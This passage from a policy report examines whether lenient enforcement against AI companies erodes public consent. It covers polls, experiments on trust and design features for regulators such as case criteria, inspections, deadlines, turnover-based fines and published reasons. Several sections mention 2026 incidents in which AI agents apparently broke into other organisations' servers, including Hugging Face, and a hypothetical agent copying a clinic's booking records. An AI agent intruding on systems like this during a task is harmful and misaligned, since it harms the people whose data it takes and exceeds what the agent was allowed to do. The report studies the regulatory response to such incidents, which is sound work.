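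Exposing wrongdoing also had mixed effects in Mexico. Before local elections in 2009, Alberto Chong and colleagues gave voters leaflets with information from official audits. They report in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (2015) that evidence of serious corruption reduced turnout and votes for both the governing party and its challengers. Some voters seem to have concluded that nobody was worth supporting. The leaflets didn't announce any punishment, so the results show the effects of exposure alone.

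Enforcement can still change what the powerful do. Brazil chose municipalities by lottery for audits of their spending. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited, mainly because officials there thought legal punishment more likely. A government that judged such a programme only by its effect on public trust might abandon it even though it reduced corruption.

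The damage to trust may be smaller when an AI regulator punishes a company than it was in China, where the investigators and the accused belonged to the same regime and each case reflected badly on both. A prosecution of OpenAI would mainly expose the company's own conduct. The regulator's reputation would suffer if the evidence showed that officials had known about that conduct and ignored it, and a regulator in that position would have a reason not to prosecute.

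### How well the findings apply to AI companies

Cummings worked for the government that made the rules, which probably made the public reaction stronger. His behaviour looked hypocritical, and it also suggested that someone with access to the best advice did not think the rules essential. When a regulator leaves an AI company alone, the public gets no similar evidence about whether the regulator believes in its own rules. People might think the regulator weak, short of evidence or too close to the industry, or they might blame only the officials involved. After the 2009 scandal over British politicians' expenses, voters thought less of their own MP if he or she was implicated, but this did not measurably reduce their trust in politicians generally or in democracy.

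Almost everyone also had to make sacrifices during lockdown. Some people missed funerals while Cummings drove to Durham. AI regulation requires much less of the public, so people have less reason to feel cheated.

The table ranks the evidence by how well it carries over to AI enforcement, starting with the most relevant.

| Evidence | What carries over | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publicised penalties against American firms | Regulators dealing with companies, and records of actual violations | The regulator punished someone, so the effect of leniency is an inference |
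| Confidence in government after the Cummings affair | The public watching a famous case in which nobody faced consequences | The offender belonged to the authority |
| Nadler's mock juries | Onlookers learning that someone escaped punishment | Imaginary verdicts and inconsistent results |
| Biased audits in the game by Columbus and colleagues | Unequal enforcement of one rule, assigned at random | Small stakes, and no rich or powerful players |
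| Corruption cases in China and Mexico | Real misconduct by powerful people | Public officials as offenders, in very different political systems |
| Adherence to lockdown after the Cummings affair | Ordinary people deciding whether to obey | A daily duty that AI law does not impose, and weak evidence of any effect |

The ranking of these studies depends on the purpose. The studies of penalties are the most useful for predicting whether other companies will comply, but they provide no evidence about public trust. The Cummings study is the best guide to trust, and it suggests that a single unpunished case can quickly lower confidence in an authority. An AI regulator would not necessarily suffer a similar fall, since most people have never heard of the regulator and may have little confidence in it to lose.

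## What the public wants from AI regulation and whom it trusts to enforce it

Pollsters often ask whether people want rules on AI, but they seldom ask what people think of the officials who enforce them. Support for rules is therefore the best documented of the four parts of public consent. There is some evidence on trust, less on willingness to bear costs, and almost none on whether people accept enforcement decisions.

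### Support for rules in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, respondents rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

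Each respondent then made nine choices between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Randomizing these features let the researchers measure how much each one influenced people's choices.

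People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about three points each. The table gives the gaps by country, in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

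| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

The preference for safety was strong in five of the seven countries, but the preference for government was weak or absent in most of them. For AI in the workplace, the full sample had no clear preference between government and firms. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about safety and more about having government in charge. Officials who mostly meet people like these may misjudge what the wider public wants.

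The experiment did not vary how equally an authority enforces the rules, and the questionnaire did not ask about it. The choice between government and firms concerned only who develops the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in line with public preferences is more likely to win trust and compliance, but they base this on earlier research, including Tyler's, and did not measure compliance.

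Trust in government did not predict support for regulation. After adjustment for age, education, perceived risk and other differences, people with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with low confidence. The true difference probably lies between −0.03 and 0.28 points, so a large effect is unlikely. People with more confidence in government did have a stronger preference for government over firms. Distrust therefore seems to affect whom people want in charge more than whether they want rules.

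### Support for rules in the United States

American polls from autumn 2026 show similarly broad support. In an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California (USC), 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who used AI every day (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

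Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults in late September and found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from the same month, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

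The USC question combines two parts of consent. Someone who says the government is doing "too little" wants more rules, or stricter use of existing ones, and is also criticising the government. Someone angry that nobody had prosecuted OpenAI would probably give this answer, and so would someone who had never heard of the case but worried about losing their job.

Broad support for regulation may also be shallow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had helped to defeat, so its finding that voters want the public rather than billionaires to decide AI's future deserves some caution. The low ranking is more believable, because a group campaigning on AI has no reason to make the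 issue look unimportant. If the ranking is right, few people would change their vote over a lenient enforcement decision.

### Willingness to bear costs

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% said the reverse.

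Respondents in both polls could choose safety without giving anything up. Slower development is a distant drawback, and some people would not consider it a drawback, since 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought a slowdown would be good. Neither question mentioned higher taxes to pay for inspectors or longer waits for products respondents wanted. Many people also value what regulation might put at risk. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China.

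In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre, a building that houses AI computers, in their community. This shows opposition to a burden from the AI industry, not to the costs of regulating it, and some of them might gladly pay for stricter rules.

### Trust in companies and in government

Americans trust AI companies very little. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government.

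The figures on trust in government are a poor guide to trust in an AI regulator. USC's question was only about data centres, where the main disputes are over electricity, water and noise. According to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. But a president's rating reflects party loyalty as well as policy. None of these questions named a body that could act against an AI company, such as the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general.

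Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah quoted by the Associated Press, did make the complaint about leniency, saying the government was "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". It isn't clear how many people share her view. A search of news coverage found no poll that asked whether authorities give AI companies special treatment or what penalties the companies should face, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether people accept the decisions authorities have made.

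Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents generally trusted technology companies more than their own government, especially in India and South Africa. A regulator that punished a popular company in those countries might lose public support, while an American regulator would gain it.

There is otherwise little information from outside the United States. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, but they were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, not how governments should regulate it. The paper argues that trust in technology companies, regulators, scientific experts and AI systems is not interchangeable. A survey question about "the government" could therefore miss a loss of trust in one agency.

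### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

If lenient treatment of AI companies had changed public opinion, the change should appear in polls taken after July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated changed little. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but chance could explain a rise of that size, and both polls came after the disclosure.

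Opposition to a local data centre grew from 65% in March to 72% in September, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Claims Journal links the backlash to rising electricity prices, and lenient enforcement is an unlikely cause. Rice (2026), in *Poll*, also reported in June, before the attack, that many Americans already thought there was too little regulation.

Pollsters have asked most often about the speed of AI development. The figures in the table come from *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

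| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should US AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should they stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
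| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The 12-point gap between the 59% in January and the 71% in October may come from the polls' different wording rather than from alarm at the summer's events. The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were taken about a week apart, yet their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question tied a pause to the evaluation of safety, which probably made a pause sound more reasonable.

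The figures by party are weak evidence that opinion changed. Among Republicans, 54% said AI was moving too fast in both the Fox News poll in January and the AP-NORC poll in September. Among Democrats, 64% said so in January and 76% in September. If the gap between the parties did widen, Trump's opposition to a slowdown may explain it better than the incidents do, since Republicans heard about the incidents too.

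### More demand for rules, less trust in the regulator

The main concern is that people who see the powerful escape regulation will stop accepting it themselves. Alternatively, distrust of companies and apparent leniency may make people want more regulation but trust the regulator less.

Many people who distrust the government still want it to regulate more. In the USC survey, 78% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 59% did not trust it at all on the subject. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, 37% of respondents held both views (78 + 59 − 100 = 37).

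The rival reading also implies that people who distrust AI companies want more regulation. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting it, but don't estimate the strength of the link. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, provide better evidence from a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. After controlling for trust in government, trust in AI technology, perceived risks of AI and various other factors, they found that each standard deviation of additional trust in AI companies was associated with 0.14 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

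In the 2023 survey, greater trust in government was associated with more support for restricting AI, the opposite of the pattern for trust in companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust in government was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.12 more for banning its most advanced forms. This seems to support the worry about lost consent, because it suggests that people who stop trusting the government may also stop supporting strict rules.

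But the finding depends on which other attitudes the researchers hold constant. By itself, their measure of trust in government was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies, and the two kinds of trust had opposite associations with support for a slowdown. The measure also combined a question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On the trust question alone, people who trusted governments more seem to have been less keen on a slowdown. So support for strict rules may go with belief in the government's ability to enforce them, rather than with trust in its motives.

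If people think a regulator spared a large company because it lacked the power to act, some may give up on regulation, while others may want the regulator to have more power. If they think the regulator was doing the company a favour, they may want a different regulator. Neither survey asked people why they distrusted the government, and both took place before the intrusions of 2026.

Perceived risk further complicates the rival reading. It was the strongest predictor in the 2023 survey. A one-standard-deviation increase went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. News that AI agents had broken into other companies' servers would make AI seem riskier even if prosecutors had charged everyone involved, so any rise in demand for regulation after July could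 be a response to the hacking rather than to the lack of punishment.

Party loyalty could also produce the pattern, even if nobody was thinking about enforcement. Democrats in 2026 had reasons to distrust a Republican administration and were more worried about AI. They would tend to want more regulation and express less trust in the government, regardless of what prosecutors did.

On balance, the surveys are evidence against the simple idea that people who distrust the government reject AI regulation. They fit the rival reading reasonably well, but they cannot show that leniency raised demand for rules or lowered trust in the enforcer. Showing either effect would require measuring the same attitudes with and without a lenient decision.

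### An experiment that could decide the question

A search of academic preprints found no study linking perceived unequal enforcement of AI rules to any part of public consent. A survey experiment could test for a link fairly cheaply.

Each participant would read a short news item about two AI developers, one with 5,000 employees and the other with 12. During tests, an AI agent from each company broke into a clinic's booking system and copied the same number of records. The regulator fined one developer and spared the other. The items would differ in only two ways:

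- whether the regulator spared the large developer or the small one
- whether the regulator gave a reason

The regulator treats the companies unequally in every version, so a difference between the versions would show how people react to favouring the large company rather than to inconsistency in general. Every version would also mention that the spared company had reported its break-in first, but only half would quote the regulator giving this as the reason. If the other half left this fact out, the explanation might work simply by telling readers something new that made the two cases less alike.

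After reading the item, participants would answer questions on all four parts of consent:

- **Support for rules:** how far they agree that AI requires regulation, in the wording used by Lundgren and Tallberg.
- **Trust in the enforcer:** their confidence in this regulator and, separately, in the national government.
- **Acceptance of decisions:** whether the regulator's decision should stand even if they disagree with it.
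- **Willingness to bear costs:** how much of their payment for the survey they would give up to fund inspections of AI companies.

The last measure uses real money because people can easily overstate what they would give up. If the worry about lost consent is right, all four measures will be lower when the regulator spares the large developer. If the rival reading is right, support for rules will be higher but trust in the regulator will be lower. If the developer's size makes no difference, that would suggest people mind favouritism towards the powerful no more than other unequal treatment.

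The researchers should also ask how harmful each break-in seemed, because respondents might assume that a large company's agent did more damage. Readers in the Dutch experiment on traffic stops similarly imagined details that the stories had left out. Questions about party loyalty and trust in AI companies should come before the news item so that it cannot influence the answers.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A reasonable choice is 0.2 standard deviations, which would be about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale of support for regulation, judging by the spread of American answers in the seven-country survey. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80%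 chance of passing that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This gives:

0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

The experiment therefore needs about 392 people per group, or 1,568 for the four versions. Testing four outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers could limit this risk by using a significance level of 1.25% for each outcome, but they would then need about 560 people per group.

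Testing whether reasons reduce the damage takes a much larger sample. The test compares the effect of favouring the large company when the regulator gives a reason with the effect when it gives none. The standard error of the difference between these effects is √(4/*n*), so detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 784 people per group. If favouring the large company lowered trust by 0.2 standard deviations and a reason halved the damage, the difference would be only 0.1. Detecting it would take 3,136 people per group, or 12,544 altogether, a little fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

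Careless reading would increase the sample sizes needed. About 39% of respondents in the seven-country survey failed a demanding check of whether they had read a question to the end. If 40% of participants skimmed the news item and did not react to it, a true effect of 0.2 would shrink to 0.12 in the full sample, and the basic comparison would need about 1,090 people per group instead of 392.

An experiment of this kind measures how people react to one invented story within minutes of reading it, so researchers should question the same people again a few weeks later. They could also study a real decision, such as the European Commission's on whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviewing the same Europeans before and after that decision could show whether their trust in the Commission and their support for the AI Act moved in the same direction or in opposite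 directions.

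## Choosing which firms to investigate and explaining the choice

Suppose a clinic complains to a regulator that an AI company's agent has copied its booking records. The regulator must decide whether to open a case, where to look for evidence, how long to take, how large a fine to impose and, if it drops the case, whether to tell anyone why. In each decision, officials could favour a powerful company without leaving much trace. Regulators in older fields have found ways to make such favours harder to hide, but AI regulators have adopted only some of them.

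### Criteria for opening a case

When a regulator publishes its criteria in advance, outsiders can check whether a case it ignored should have qualified. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority cannot pursue every suspected cartel, so it publishes the principles it uses to choose. Officials weigh the likely benefit of a case to consumers and the economy, its strategic importance, cost and risk, and whether another body is better placed to act. These principles are too broad to determine which cases officials take, but an official who dropped a case to please a minister would have to give one of the published reasons, and outsiders could compare that reason with the authority's decisions in other cases.

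European data protection authorities have more precise criteria for penalties. Under guidelines that their joint board adopted in 2023, an authority grades the seriousness of each infringement as low, medium or high. It then sets a starting amount of up to 10% of the legal maximum fine for low seriousness, 10–20% for medium and 20–100% for high, and adjusts that amount for the company's size and conduct. If an authority called an infringement highly serious but started at 5%, any reader of the decision could spot the discrepancy.

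The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides that the Commission "may" open proceedings against makers of general-purpose AI models over relevant conduct, but does not specify how it should choose between companies. The regulation therefore does not explain why the Commission's inquiries into the intrusions apparently left out Google. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. That would be a sensible criterion if the Commission applied it to every company whose model had hacked someone.

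One difference in how firms are treated is at least public. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the AI Office's full powers were due to start in August 2026 for newer models, but in August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. For a year, two companies whose models did the same damage could be treated differently because the models were released at different times.

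### Random and scheduled inspections

Regulators choose much of what they look at based on complaints and news stories, but some breaches produce neither. Random inspections can find these breaches. They also show how common breaches are in each group of firms, which outsiders need to know to judge whether ordinary inspections are biased.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues found that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They also used the agency's audits of a small random sample of returns, which it conducts to estimate how much tax people underpay.

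The random audits showed who had underpaid, and the researchers concluded that choosing returns by the amount of unpaid tax would not have produced the gap. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the tax credit that the agency audited cheaply by post, a practice Charles Rettig had defended to Congress. The agency's head told the Senate in May 2023 that its own early research supported the finding.

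Bank supervision is a better model than a lottery for choosing among five leading AI developers, because a lottery among so few firms would reveal very little. American law requires supervisors to examine every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Since every bank is due for an examination, an examiner's visit does not imply suspicion, and a missed visit is easy to notice. An AI regulator could examine each leading developer once a year and choose at random which safety tests to review in detail. National authorities, which oversee thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, could choose some of the businesses they examine at random.

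The European Commission has strong powers to inspect general-purpose models, but the regulation's chapter on evaluations does not require it to carry them out regularly or at random. The Commission can demand as much access as a company gives its own employees, including the model's weights and source code. It can also make the company switch off logs of how the Commission uses that access, so that the company cannot easily learn what the evaluators are looking for.

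### Deadlines

A regulator can spare a company without ever deciding to, by not acting on its case. EU merger law prevents this by setting deadlines. The Commission normally has 25 working days to approve a merger or begin a deeper investigation, which usually lasts another 90 working days. If it misses a deadline, the merger counts as approved, so everyone can see the consequence of inaction.

That rule would not suit the clinic's complaint, because the company would benefit if officials did nothing. Data protection law instead lets complainants go to court if an authority does not handle their complaint, or does not report on its progress or outcome within three months. An EU law adopted in 2025 will give authorities 15 months to investigate cross-border cases, with up to 12 more for the most complex.

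The timing of a case can be political even when officials mean well. Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcement and public opinion* that the European Commission waited until after Hungary's 2022 election to open a rule-of-law procedure there, because it did not want to seem to be meddling. A regulator with the same freedom over timing could delay bad news about an AI company until after the company had sold shares to the public.

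AI laws set more deadlines for companies than for regulators. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The EU regulation gives a company at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but its articles on opening and closing proceedings set no deadline for the Commission's decision. The power to fine expires after a limitation period, so a company benefits if officials are slow.

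Short deadlines could also favour large companies, whose cases are usually the most complex. A regulator running out of time might accept a weak settlement from a company with 50 lawyers but finish its cases against small firms properly. Allowing extensions reduces that risk, provided the regulator has to publish each extension and the reason for it.

### Fines scaled to turnover

A fixed maximum fine favours rich companies even if officials apply it identically. SB 53's $1 million cap, for example, equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Many European laws therefore tie the maximum to turnover. In competition cases, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For serious data protection breaches, the maximum is 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

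A regulator can fine a firm less than the legal maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was a record under the EU's data protection law, but it was only about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year. Outsiders can compare penalties more easily if the regulator publishes each one as a percentage of revenue as well as in euros.

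The maximum fine for makers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can be proportionally harsher on small companies. The fixed sum applies below a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, ten times the share for a company above that threshold. *Article 101*, the European Commission's online text of the relevant part of the AI Act, requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which should prevent such a result, but protecting small developers is still left to the Commission's judgement.

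### Reasons for dropping a case

Fines attract attention, but regulators often produce no document when they decide not to act. The fraud section of the US Justice Department is a partial exception. Since 2016 it has published letters explaining why it declined to prosecute certain companies that reported their own misconduct, mostly foreign bribery. A typical letter identifies the company and the misconduct, and gives the reasons for leniency and the amount of profit the company must give up. Other companies can see from these letters what they would need to do to get the same treatment. But the department does not routinely explain cases it drops for other reasons, which would include most of those people suspect were dropped as favours.

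Published reasons may also be incomplete. In January 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation of Google's search practices and issued a statement explaining why. Two years later the *Wall Street Journal* obtained part of an internal report that the agency had released by mistake. In it, the agency's lawyers recommended suing Google over several practices, though not over the main complaint that it ranked its own services above those of rivals. The agency's economists had been more sceptical, and the commissioners may have had good reasons to disagree with the lawyers, but readers could not have learned of the disagreement from the public statement.

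The EU's AI rules require the Commission to issue a formal decision when it closes proceedings without finding grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. The duty to issue a decision applies only after the Commission has formally opened proceedings. It sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic before that stage, so it would not have to issue a decision if it dropped the matter. A business that builds on a company's model can complain and has a right to comment before the Commission closes the resulting proceedings. An organisation that was hacked by the model but has no other connection to it, such as the clinic, does not have that right.

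A useful statement in the clinic's case would list the evidence the regulator examined, the part of the breach it could not prove, and anything the company had refused to hand over. Without the last item, the public would learn that the evidence was weak but not whether the company had withheld any.

### How enforcement statistics can mislead

A regulator can repeatedly treat large companies leniently and still give a reasonable-sounding explanation for each decision. Statistics can reveal such a pattern, but they can also suggest favouritism where there is none. For example, a regulator that penalises 80% of serious breaches and 20% of minor ones, whoever commits them, will appear to favour large companies if a larger share of their breaches are minor.

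| Firms | Serious breaches penalised | Minor breaches penalised | All breaches penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Small | 48 of 60 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the regulator penalises 60% of small firms' breaches but only 35% of large firms'. Yet it treats equally serious breaches in the same way. If *s* is the share of a group's breaches that are serious, the overall penalty rate is:

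0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*

For large firms *s* is a quarter, and for small firms it is two-thirds. The whole gap comes from that difference.

To let outsiders see this, the regulator must publish the number of breaches by firm size and seriousness, including those it did not penalise. It must also define "serious" before grading the cases. It should separate types of penalty too, because a table that counts a warning letter and a €100 million fine as one penalty each could hide a lot of leniency.

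Even a detailed table can conceal favouritism if officials grade breaches dishonestly. Suppose ten of the large firms' 20 breaches were serious, but officials recorded five of those as minor. The published table would still show five serious breaches, 15 minor ones and seven penalties. Honest grading would have led to ten penalties, eight for the ten serious breaches and two for the ten minor ones. Large firms would have escaped three penalties, but the published penalty rates would still be 80% for serious breaches and 20% for minor ones, for large and small firms alike.

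Independent reviewers could detect this by grading the files again without knowing which firms they concern. Suppose they examined all 45 breaches recorded as minor, 15 by large firms and 30 by small ones, and judged that five of the large firms' breaches and one of the small firms' were serious. If six misgraded files were spread at random, five or more would belong to large firms only about 1% of the time. Reviewers would recognise some famous incidents even without names, so they might have to work from short summaries of the harm.

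Statistics are much less useful for detecting a single favour to one large firm. A regulator that penalises serious breaches 80% of the time will, by chance, penalise three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. For the few largest AI developers, published reasons in each case will therefore be more informative than penalty rates. Penalty rates also omit breaches that nobody found, which is another reason for random inspections.

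The Commission has just begun to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so it could still choose its categories before anyone knows which companies will look good under them.

### Whether the public notices

Experiments suggest that some of these steps can improve people's opinion of an authority, but most effects are modest, and some steps made no difference. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, asked 1,040 urban Chinese adults to read four stories about officials in an imaginary country who restricted street vendors, fireworks, television series or online posts. The stories varied in whether the state had issued formal rules, published them, trained staff to apply them accurately, and answered people who asked for an explanation, but the amount of enforcement stayed the same.

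Training raised the perceived legitimacy of the officials' actions by about 0.15 standard deviations, which Fu and colleagues equate to three or four percentage points of public support. Answering requests for an explanation raised it by about 0.3. Issuing rules had no significant effect, and neither did publishing them, even when combined with training.

Training is only an indirect measure of consistent enforcement, because participants did not read about officials treating two people differently. The explanations also went to the person affected, not to the public. Still, the results suggest that an AI regulator would gain more by answering the clinic's questions than by putting its criteria on a website. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) concedes that law "cannot manufacture trust" but recommends both public rulebooks and statements of reasons for AI systems that exercise power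 over people. The Chinese experiment supports the second recommendation more than the first, though Americans or Europeans might respond differently.

Information about procedure had no detectable effect on how legitimate people considered sanctions in a real and bitter dispute. In July 2022 Toshkov and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Poles about the fine of €1 million a day that the EU's top court had imposed on Poland over the independence of its judges. Everyone read a summary of the case, and five of the six groups also read an argument. Participants then rated the legitimacy of the sanctions on a seven-point scale.

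People given an argument that the procedure had been fair rated the sanctions 0.05 points lower on average than people given only the summary, and people given an argument that it had been unfair rated them 0.08 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to a third of a point, but probably not a larger one. By comparison, people who had voted for parties that supported the rule of law rated the sanctions about a point higher than people who had not voted or had chosen a party outside the dispute.

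Participants mostly believed the argument that fit their likely view of the sanctions. Among those already likely to support the sanctions, 72% found the claim of fair procedure credible, compared with 34% of the others. For the claim of unfair procedure, the figures were 33% and 74%. The argument that most Poles valued the rule of law and independent courts was the only one that seemed to work. It raised the rating by 0.29 points (*p* = 0.08), or by 0.39 among people who passed a comprehension check (*p* = 0.04). It worked mainly on those already inclined to agree.

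People who had read an argument tended to overestimate how much it had changed their minds. To find out whether its explanations work, a regulator should therefore compare the views of people who have read them with the views of people who have not, rather than ask readers whether they feel persuaded.

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* reports the most relevant experiment for AI enforcement. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people about the Dutch authorities that supervise financial markets, schools and health care. A control group read only a general description of one regulator. The other groups also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and penalised it a year later. Some of these groups also read how the regulator had decided to impose the penalty, its reasons, or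 both.

Reading about the case raised trust by about 0.35 standard deviations, judging by the published test statistics. The effect was clear for the schools inspectorate and the health care regulator, but the smaller rise for the financial regulator could have been due to chance. Giving reasons worked better than other kinds of disclosure only for the schools inspectorate. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to relate to a regulator in a technical field like finance. If so, AI regulators might face the same problem.

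The Dutch experiment does not show that explaining leniency builds trust. Participants rated the regulator only after reading that it had eventually punished the offender, so they may have rated it well because it was tough. Overall, they agreed more with the penalty than with the second chance. No participant rated a regulator that explained its leniency and never punished the offender, which is what the public would see if a prosecutor closed the OpenAI case.

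*Transparency actually*, by the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, describes an experiment on political decisions with 1,099 participants. People who thought a decision had been transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it, but how open the process really was had no direct effect on acceptance. Their impressions of openness depended largely on cues, such as what outside sources said about it. A journalist's verdict that an AI regulator is secretive might therefore outweigh hundreds of pages of published decisions, and a regulator with good publicity might seem open while revealing little.

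Full openness may also be unnecessary. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, by de Fine Licht and three colleagues, reports experiments about decisions in schools. People accepted decisions made in private more readily if the decision-makers carefully explained them afterwards. Opening the whole process increased acceptance further only when the discussion was respectful and rational. An AI regulator could therefore keep its internal debates private and lose little public acceptance, provided it explained the result.

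Participants in these experiments differed in how much they already knew. The Chinese participants judged an imaginary country, and most of the Dutch knew little about their financial regulator, but the Polish case had divided national politics for years. Explanations probably work best before people take sides. AI regulators may still have time, because most people know very little about the bodies that enforce AI law, but a prosecutor who explained a decision about OpenAI years after the intrusions might be too late.

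### Gaming, secrecy and bad news

Firms can use published criteria to stay just below the threshold for investigation. If a regulator announced that it would investigate only incidents affecting more than 1,000 people, a company might report 990. The US tax agency publishes its audit rates, but it keeps the formula that scores returns for audit secret to prevent this kind of gaming. An AI regulator could publish the factors it considers without exact cut-offs, and inspect some cases below the cut-offs at random.

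The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is under the computing threshold for extra duties, on grounds that include its capabilities and number of users. This discretion makes it harder for companies to avoid the duties by keeping a model just under the threshold. It also makes it easier for the Commission to favour some companies, so the Commission would need to explain why it designated one model and not a similar one. Sometimes, though, the regulator wants companies to stay below a threshold. For example, a company that limits its agents' access to the internet to avoid an investigation has made them safer.

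Publishing reasons can also reveal trade secrets or a security flaw that hackers could use. Under the EU regulation, a company facing a fine can see the Commission's evidence with business secrets blacked out, while a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full documents under strict conditions. The Commission can also ask companies to mark confidential passages in its decisions. A regulator could use similar arrangements when it declines to pursue a case, publishing a short statement and giving independent reviewers the full version. It could withhold details of a security flaw until the company had fixed it.

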